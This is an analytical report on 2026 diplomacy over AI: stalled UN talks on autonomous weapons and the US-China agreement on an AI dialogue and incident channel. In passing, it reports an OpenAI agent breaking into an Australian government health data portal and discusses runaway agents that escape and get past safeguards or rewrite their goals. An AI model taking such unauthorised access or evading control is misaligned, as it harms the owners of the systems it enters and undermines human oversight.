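These polls are a poor guide to what governments do. Russians and Chinese gave similar answers, but Russia has led the opposition to a treaty while China has kept its position vague. South Koreans were among the most hostile to autonomous weapons in the survey, but their government prefers a non-binding agreement, as does Germany's. Perhaps few voters in either country think about the subject except when pollsters ask about it.

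The Ipsos question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It also left out two points that a defence minister would raise, namely that an enemy might have such weapons and that they might save soldiers' lives. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how such details affected Americans' views in experiments published in 2016. Respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more supportive of the United States developing them. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

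Horowitz's results resemble what Gallup found about nuclear tests in the 1950s, when many Americans wanted both sides to stop but far fewer wanted the United States to stop alone. Americans might therefore support a treaty that bound every major power but not one that left out Russia and China. The experiments don't settle this, because Horowitz described rival programmes, not treaties that rivals had refused to sign.

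### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol by continuing to object.

The rule has a purpose. Armies that rely on a weapon will not join a forum where others can outvote them, and a ban matters most if those armies obey it. India's ambassador made this argument in September 2026, praising the convention for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. But according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, the parties have adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (In 2003 they did add a protocol on clearing up explosives after a war.)

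The parties took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after the London launch. The campaign can reasonably claim some of the credit, although a UN human rights investigator had also called for a moratorium that May. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three rounds of informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts then took over, and the parties have since changed its task several times.

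| Decision | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | Elaborate "possible measures" by consensus |
| 2023 | Formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" |
| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, and recommend its legal form in 2028 |

The 2021 wording comes from a document issued for the expert group (United Nations, 2022), and the 2023 wording comes from a later document (United Nations, 2025). Each task goes a little further than the last, but none requires anyone to finish a treaty.

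A state can also use procedure to prevent discussion. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers attending, so the parties held their whole annual meeting informally and negotiated behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The parties' 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, the group reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

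### The experts' text

The experts finished their work early on 5 September 2026 with a text that every party accepted. The parties had taken more than a decade to agree on its description of the weapons. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The description is based on what a weapon does, so whether the weapon learns or looks like a robot doesn't matter.

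The agreed text also calls for human judgement and control so that armies comply with the law, and for measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. This was a gain, since states that rejected a treaty now accepted the campaign's main idea in some form. But Italy's delegate noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Russia wanted each state to decide how to do so.

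Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and some others had removed from the text. The text now covers only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and not other international law such as human rights. It no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. That last deletion matters because a commander can hardly control a weapon if he can't predict what it will do.

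### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from Monday 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Before anyone could debate the proposal, Russia objected to letting the European Union and campaign groups take part as observers, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. They spent much of the week in closed informal talks.

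By Friday night, a compromise draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which carries AFP reporting. The protocol would mainly have set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and could have added further rules where appropriate. Before midnight, delegates spent a long time huddled around the Russian representative.

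The parties reached agreement shortly before five on Saturday morning. The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument on applying humanitarian law to the weapons, together with other possible measures. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The quarrel over procedure also kept the conference from its intended main task of reviewing how states were applying the existing protocols.

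#### The 163 votes

A month earlier, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states had voted to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Campaigners and reporters use several other counts of support, which measure different things.

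| Count | What the states supported | When |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A General Assembly committee's call for negotiations | October 2026 |
| 130 | A binding instrument, at some point | By August 2026 |
| About 100 | Binding rules soon | November 2026 |
| 76, of which 70 belong to the convention | Moving to negotiations | September 2026 |

The 130 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the 76 from Human Rights Watch, and the figure of about 100 from Khaama Press, which relays Reuters.

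A government can easily vote for a resolution because it creates no obligation. All UN members can vote on it, including those outside the convention. The count of 163 therefore overstates how many states would give up a weapon, though even the strictest count is a majority of the convention's parties.

The number of votes also hasn't grown much. In 2023, 164 states, including the United States, voted in the same committee for the first resolution on the subject. In 2025 the number was 156. But the resolutions now ask for more. Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted that the 2025 resolution asked states to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 resolution called for negotiations outright. So the campaign has kept its majority while asking for more, but has lost the United States, its most powerful supporter.

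The votes give little sign that the alarm about AI in summer 2026 changed governments' positions on autonomous weapons. Seven more states voted yes than the year before, but none of the important opponents changed position. That may be because the Hugging Face breach had nothing to do with weapons, or because governments had made up their minds years earlier. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposing a treaty at the previous review conference, in December 2021, according to Reuters sources cited in Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*.

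### Who blocked the treaty

Reports of the November conference disagree about who was to blame. Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press and InfoCom, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, but mainly Russia for that week's obstruction. The Guardian's account, which Antena 3 followed, clearly blames Russia most. Diplomats told the paper that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept.

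Russia voted against the General Assembly resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and considered their aim unacceptable, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The United Nations record of the 2023 debate gives the fuller argument that such resolutions would undermine the expert group, the "only and best forum" for the subject.

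In September 2026 the parties discussed the experts' text at a preparatory meeting, automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". The American delegate praised the text, asked for several more years of talks with more meetings each year, and left the type of mandate open. Austria replied that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

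Russia opposed holding negotiations at all and obstructed the meeting. The United States also opposed what the campaign wanted, but it did not obstruct the meeting and was willing to keep working on an instrument as long as the process was slow and the result was non-binding. HeadTopics reports that Washington proposed a five-year process for a non-binding text, while campaigners wanted a binding one in a year.

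Other governments were also reluctant. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among states that are developing such weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position was more mixed. Its delegate said in September that the new mandate could be for negotiations. In November France was trying to combine binding and non-binding rules, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

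The consensus rule makes it hard to know how many states would have blocked a treaty. Once Russia had objected, no other government needed to, and each could still look cooperative. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others were behind Russia. If the diplomat was right, Russia alone probably kept the campaign from getting the framework protocol. But that draft mostly restated existing law, and the American vote in October makes it unlikely that Washington would have accepted the prohibitions campaigners wanted.

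### Did the campaign overstate the danger?

Some scholars partly blame the campaign itself. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared it with the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers and concluded that it had copied them too closely. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) went further in *When stigmatization does not work*, published in AI & Society. They share the campaign's ethical goals but argue that it "over-securitised" its subject, presenting the weapons as such a grave threat that a ban became harder to get.

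Solovyeva and Hynek start from the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon. They place weapons on two scales, one for how much of an attack the weapon carries out by itself, from finding a target to hitting it, and one for whether it follows a script or can learn and adapt to its surroundings. A landmine kills without human intervention, but its script is purely mechanical. A Patriot missile battery can defend a site almost by itself, but within tight limits and against objects, not people. Israel's Harpy drone can loiter for hours and then dive at a radar it has detected, in an area that humans have chosen. They reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons that can "select" a human target, "decide" to attack it and carry out the attack, by adapting rather than by following a script.

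Campaigners needed a simpler message, and according to Solovyeva and Hynek, they blurred the complexity of the issue with science fiction, above all *The Terminator*. The article describes two mechanisms. Hybridisation widened the campaign's support by bringing different kinds of supporters together around a loosely defined "killer robot", which might be a weapon already in use or one from a film. Grafting deepened the sense of danger by attaching the new cause to older ones, so that people's horror at landmines carried over to machines that work quite differently. Both mechanisms also distorted the public's picture of the weapons, which made it easy for opponents to dismiss the campaign.

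Some evidence suggests that films affect public opinion of autonomous weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 study that Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to these weapons. This doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since people with realistic worries may also enjoy such films.

China's position is better evidence for the argument. In 2018 its diplomats said they favoured a ban on using autonomous weapons, but described them as machines that nobody could stop once started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. No army would want such a machine, so China could support the ban and keep developing real autonomous weapons. That would have been harder if the campaign had talked about those weapons from the start.

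#### The campaign's likely reply

Campaigners would probably answer that the weapons now exist. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls them "already a reality", and Stop Killer Robots says armies are deploying them in Ukraine. The campaign has also become more precise. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that by 2021 it spoke less of "fully autonomous" weapons and described systems in which sensors determine the exact target, time and place of an attack.

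Campaigners could add that a dull campaign would have achieved less, since governments rarely spend 13 years discussing a weapon the public has never heard of. In their view, the obstacle is a few states that use the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put it in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* after the 2021 conference.

The events of 2026 mostly support the campaign on this last point. If confusion about the weapons had been the main obstacle, agreement on a description should have opened the way to a treaty. In September the states agreed on a description, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us", but eleven weeks later they still couldn't agree to negotiate a binding text. In the September statements, Russia argued that existing law was enough and that the weapons had advantages. The opponents didn't call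 killer robots science fiction, and only India's warning against "stigmatization of emerging technologies" sounded like a reaction to the campaign's tone.

But the same events partly support the approach that Solovyeva and Hynek recommend, a debate among experts that aims for whatever everyone can accept. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said that working through a common text had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. That work produced the first substantive agreed text. However, what everyone could accept was close to existing law, which shows the limits of the approach.

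Military value explains the result better than the campaign's rhetoric or the definition. States banned blinding lasers by consensus because few armies wanted them, and Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons because he had better weapons. Autonomous drones are becoming more useful because a drone that can finish an attack by itself still works when the enemy jams its radio link, which armies have seen happen often in Ukraine. A more careful campaign might have got an agreed text several years sooner, but it would still have faced opposition from states that wanted to keep the weapon.

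### A treaty without the military powers

The campaign says that the forum matters less than starting negotiations. It has three ways round the consensus rule, none of them perfect.

Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Seventy had backed negotiations by September 2026, so there seems to be enough support to call one. However, the article requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus. Russia could argue that it would therefore still have a veto at the conference.

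Alternatively, the General Assembly could start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A group of willing governments could also invite others to separate talks, as Canada did with landmines. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in 2021 that they were open to going outside the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

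Not every supporter of a treaty would join breakaway talks. In September 2026 South Africa called for negotiations but warned in the same statement against moving them to another forum, saying that competing forums would deepen the divisions. A breakaway treaty could therefore start with fewer than the 163 states that voted in favour.

The members of such a treaty could agree on stronger terms, including the campaign's demand for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts did not discuss. They might also influence states that stayed out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and has paid for a great deal of mine clearance. The landmine treaty's members have destroyed more than 50 million mines.

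That influence weakens when states feel threatened. In late 2024 the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. If they joined a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to sign, the same governments would again be giving up a weapon that Russia could keep, and one that is probably more useful to them than mines.

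Violators would also be harder to shame. A mine stays in the ground where people can find it, and its injuries are easy to recognise. A drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a human operator, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much humans were involved in an attack. An army could turn autonomy on or off with a software update and deny it. If the major powers didn't join a treaty, its members would have no access to the records that could disprove the denial.

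A treaty might have its greatest effect on trade. Most armies buy their drones abroad, and if a hundred states refused to buy models that operate without human control, manufacturers would have a reason to build models with a human in control. But the largest manufacturers sell first to their own governments, and most of those governments would stay outside the treaty.

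## How alarm brought the United States and China to talk

The United States and China need only each other's consent to make a deal on AI, so Russia can't block them as it blocked the talks on autonomous weapons. Even so, three years of talks produced very little: a pledge about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

| Meeting | Main fear | Who voiced it | Result | Form |
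|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI in general | Both leaders | Plan for official talks | Each government's summary |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Runaway AI; American export controls | US delegation; Chinese delegation | No agreement | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | A machine starting a nuclear war | Both leaders | Humans decide on nuclear use | Each government's summary |
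| Contacts before the Beijing summit, May 2026 | AI-driven cyberattacks | Officials on both sides | Discussion of an emergency channel | Officials' remarks to reporters |
| Washington, September 2026 | Runaway agents, cyberattacks by non-state groups | Negotiators | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate published statements |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Machines making major military decisions | Both leaders, according to Scott Bessent | Humans always take part | Bessent's television interview |

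### From Woodside to Lima

On 15 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Both governments announced afterwards that their officials would hold talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals.

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls. The United States had stopped selling China its most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and had tightened the rules a month before Woodside. The Chinese diplomats therefore wanted to discuss the controls, which were already hurting their companies, rather than the danger the Americans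 wanted to discuss, which had not yet appeared.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought that loss of control seemed remote to them because Chinese companies were mostly fitting AI into particular industries. American companies, by contrast, were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claimed. In his view, China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. If he is right, China's indifference in Geneva was partly a bargaining position.

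Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was narrower than the Los Angeles Times suggests when it describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. AI may still analyse the warning data that a person relies on when deciding whether to launch, and such data can be wrong, as it was in the American false alarm of 1979.

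The pledge required little of either side, since neither had said it wanted a machine to launch its missiles, and the United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022. It also had nothing to do with chips, so Chinese officials had no reason to see it as an attempt to hold their industry back. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". He urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found they "didn't seem particularly interested".

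### What Mythos changed

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, around the time their governments agreed to a trade truce, but they did not set up an AI dialogue. Seven months later, American officials were preparing for Trump's state visit to China and exploring an emergency channel for AI.

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the reason was alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. People in government and industry considered it an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health services. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

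At this point the officials mostly feared what people might do with a model like Mythos, although its unpredictability also worried them. The two sides had different reasons for alarm. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch up with their American competitors. A Chinese official who heard this could want talks because he feared an attack on Chinese computers, or because he hoped they would slow the Americans down.

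Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told the newspaper that there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance. The White House was moving ahead despite this, but cautiously. One senior official said the administration wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start a conversation, and had not decided what the channel would look like or how formal it would be.

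The summer's incidents added the fear of machines acting on their own. After the Hugging Face breach, Australia, a US ally, reported that an agent from the American company OpenAI had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents did the same to sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would convince the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

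### The September agreement

Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI in the United States on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, during the eighth round of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks two years earlier, but trade officials were now handling the subject.

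According to Arab48, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The examples did not include attacks by either state. Both governments can condemn a criminal gang or a malfunctioning agent without accusing each other.

In public, both governments played down the danger. Trump had just dismissed concern about AI as a "hoax", and China's foreign ministry had accused Washington of "fearmongering". Their negotiators still planned for the kind of accident that people had warned about.

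The summit produced a formal AI agreement, although at first it seemed to have ended without one, as Kelly and colleagues wrote on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a list of results that included the agreement, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents.

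The two versions are nearly identical. The White House wrote "SI" throughout where China wrote "AI", even though the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese "in November 2026".

Both sides left important details open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 reported that the White House had not named the agencies that would run it. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an unnamed person close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a lack of time for the gaps and said the two sides would take up specific problems in November.

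AI was one item among many at the summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the meeting as more pomp than substance and reports that it also led to Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and two pandas for an American zoo. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) links the AI channel to a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is closer to the purpose of the 1963 hotline.

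### What the incident channel would need

The two governments can't use a channel to warn each other until several other arrangements are in place. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power company's computers, the American company would have to notice, which OpenAI failed to do in July, and then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington would then have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing, and someone with technical knowledge would have to explain it to a counterpart who could understand it.

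Experts disagree somewhat about which incidents should prompt a call. Triolo expects the usual trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which could happen often and might be trivial in many cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments will concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would mean fewer calls, but the first might come after people had died. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

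Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, listed similar questions for the November round. The governments would have to decide which incidents to report, how soon, and with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. The last question goes beyond the 1971 Soviet-American accidents agreement, which had no penalties. The account also called for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to China's state security ministry, has also proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks.

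Shared terms would solve a problem, since Guo and Zhang found that the two governments mean different things by "safety". If a Chinese official can report a wave of political deepfakes as an AI safety incident and an American official considers it free speech, the channel will cause quarrels. A short list of events, such as an AI agent entering a power grid, might avoid this more easily than a shared theory of risk. Negotiating terms could become a delaying tactic, though, if the parties spent as long on them as the weapons experts in Geneva did.

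A government that honestly reported how an agent escaped would also reveal to the other side what the agent could do and which safeguards it had got past. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect such information. The Soviet Union and the United States had similarly worried about inspectors in 1958, but a telephone call about a runaway missile revealed far less than a technical report on a frontier model would.

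### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November 2026 Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

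Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this agreement among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip.

Everything known about the agreement comes from Bessent, because neither government included it in a written statement. According to Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. This neither contradicts nor confirms Bessent's account. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in July, so his statement in Shenzhen could have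 been a general remark that Bessent described as something more definite.

The leaders could produce a written text when they wanted one. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That wording already existed, since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used it in 1985 and the five main nuclear powers had repeated it in 2022. A statement on military AI would have needed new wording that both the American and Chinese armed forces could accept.

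The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima pledge, because it applies to conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, but it is much less precise. It is usually clear whether someone has used a nuclear weapon, but commanders can argue about what makes an operation "major". Centrum.cz asks whether one officer's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. If a single approval were enough, an army could approve an offensive in the morning and let drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

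Trump's language had also changed. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but later he said, "I don't mind guardrails." After Shenzhen he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He did not say what the guardrails were, and at the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins the technology wins.

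#### The missing follow-up

The promised November round should have settled some of these details. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that Bessent's and He's teams had been discussing the agenda and participants. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month.

In early December it was unclear whether the round had taken place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, says the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

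The two governments announce even minor meetings. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry reported the meeting the next day even though the group had reached no specific agreement, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. An AI round on 27 November would have been more newsworthy. The most likely explanation for the silence is that the governments postponed the round, but they may have met quietly.

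### Why the results stayed small

American policy has done much to feed the suspicion that Sullivan described in his remark about a trap. Washington proposed safety talks in 2023 just after tightening its chip controls, and in 2026 it tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but a Chinese official who saw both announcements in the same week might doubt that. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, told a meeting in Shenzhen on 7 November that it was foolish to approach AI with fear, suspicion and confrontation, and that both countries should stop stretching the idea of national security, HK01 reported.

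American officials doubt that China would keep its promises, or that they could tell if it didn't. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community find it hard to believe that China is not pursuing AGI, and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". In hindsight, officials also believe that American companies lost out from China's entry into the World Trade Organization and from the cybersecurity agreement that Barack Obama made with Beijing. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which China obtains concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party.

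None of this prevented a channel for talks, which needs almost no trust, but it did rule out any limits on what companies build. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. Sears would have called this an unstable distribution of power.

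#### The argument that slowing down hands over the lead

The most common objection to limits in both countries is that the rival would not observe them. Mehta summarised the American version, which is that the race has one winner and the United States must speed up to win. After Shenzhen, Bessent added that leading American laboratories are the best defence against attacks by "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that any AI-based attack comes from such models, which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face breach.

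Some invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose each country that races adds a probability *r* of a disaster, in which each country would lose 100 units. If one country slows down alone, it loses 10 units of power and its rival gains them. The table gives a country's expected loss, with gains shown as negative. For simplicity, it adds the two countries' risks together.

| Choice | Rival races | Rival slows |
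|---|---|---|
| Race, if *r* is 6% | 12 | −4 |
| Slow, if *r* is 6% | 16 | 0 |
| Race, if *r* is 15% | 30 | 5 |
| Slow, if *r* is 15% | 25 | 0 |

When *r* is 6%, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. A treaty could help, but each side would need to check that the other was complying. When *r* is 15%, a country does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so it needs no treaty. The threshold here is 10%, where *r* times the cost of the disaster equals the power a country loses by slowing alone.

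Alarm about loss of control therefore changes what a government does on its own only above a certain level. Below that level, alarm makes a mutual deal more valuable but does not remove the temptation to cheat. Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins implies that the power at stake is enormous, in which case even a substantial risk would not persuade him to slow down alone.

The example leaves out the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which both countries would get later if they slowed down. It also assumes that neither country loses power when both slow down. China might disagree, because a joint slowdown while it is behind could keep it behind. The Soviet Union had the same objection to Baruch's plan in 1946.

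The argument assumes that China is close behind, but Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot". A large lead would let American companies spend some time on safety and stay ahead. Chan said that Trump's confidence in the lead made him freer to approve talks. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, doubts that the two countries are in the same race, because China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing and other industries. If he is right, an American pause would not give China the prize that Washington is competing for.

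In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training cheaper models to imitate their answers, and of removing safety protections in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. How much Chinese companies depend on copying is disputed. If they depend on it heavily, American advances also help them advance, and an American slowdown would slow them too.

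Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected calls by Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow AI development. "Development is paramount", he said at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on China's AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests.

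Gao and Amodei disagree about slowing down AI development in general, but they worry about some of the same systems. Gao said that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These shared concerns would be a natural subject for the dialogue. Gong wanted companies to have a duty to report incidents, which is also the first thing the channel needs.

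### Public fear, official alarm or ordinary summitry

In 2025 the Trump administration had little interest in talking to China about AI safety. By September 2026 it had agreed to a dialogue and a channel. Public fear, officials' own alarm and the routine of summits could each explain the change.

The argument that public fear brought the two countries to talk rests mostly on timing. The September agreement came after weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics, and most Americans polled that month were worried about AI. Trump began speaking more favorably about guardrails after his party lost control of Congress in an election in which AI was an issue. Because the agreement imposed no costs on American companies, it was an easy way for a president to look responsive if he wanted to.

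But American officials were exploring a channel in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach and four months before the loudest warnings. The officials who explained the change cited Mythos and didn't mention voters. The agreement's channel for incidents also addresses none of Americans' main worries, which are jobs, children, privacy and data centres. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, removed most of the fallout that people feared. Human involvement in military decisions is closer to what the public wants, but Bessent announced it without a text, so voters have no written terms to hold either government to.

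There is better evidence for the role of officials' alarm. Sullivan, who had no reason to flatter the Trump administration, dated its change of mind to the weeks after Mythos appeared. Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks before the summit, and the two governments then set up a channel for incidents, which matches those fears. In 2024, when only the American delegation was alarmed about runaway AI, the Geneva meeting failed, but in 2026 both sides had something to fear and agreed on a small measure. Putnam's framework would predict this, because fear that rises on only one side may not produce a deal.

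This evidence has gaps. Some of it comes from anonymous officials, who would rather appear far-sighted than pressured into acting. There is even less evidence about Chinese officials, and Remler described despair among Chinese developers at falling behind, not fear of losing control. Officials' alarm also can't explain why so little followed. The summer's incidents were more frightening than Mythos had been in the spring, yet the governments apparently let the first deadline for follow-up talks pass.

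Summit diplomacy explains that better. Leaders who meet three times in a year need something to announce each time, and an AI channel takes little effort to set up and sounds important. The trade negotiators handled the AI talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. UDN's *陸前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章* reports that both leaders seem to rely on their personal relationship to keep ties stable. Once they had the September announcement for the summit, neither side had much reason to hurry over the details.

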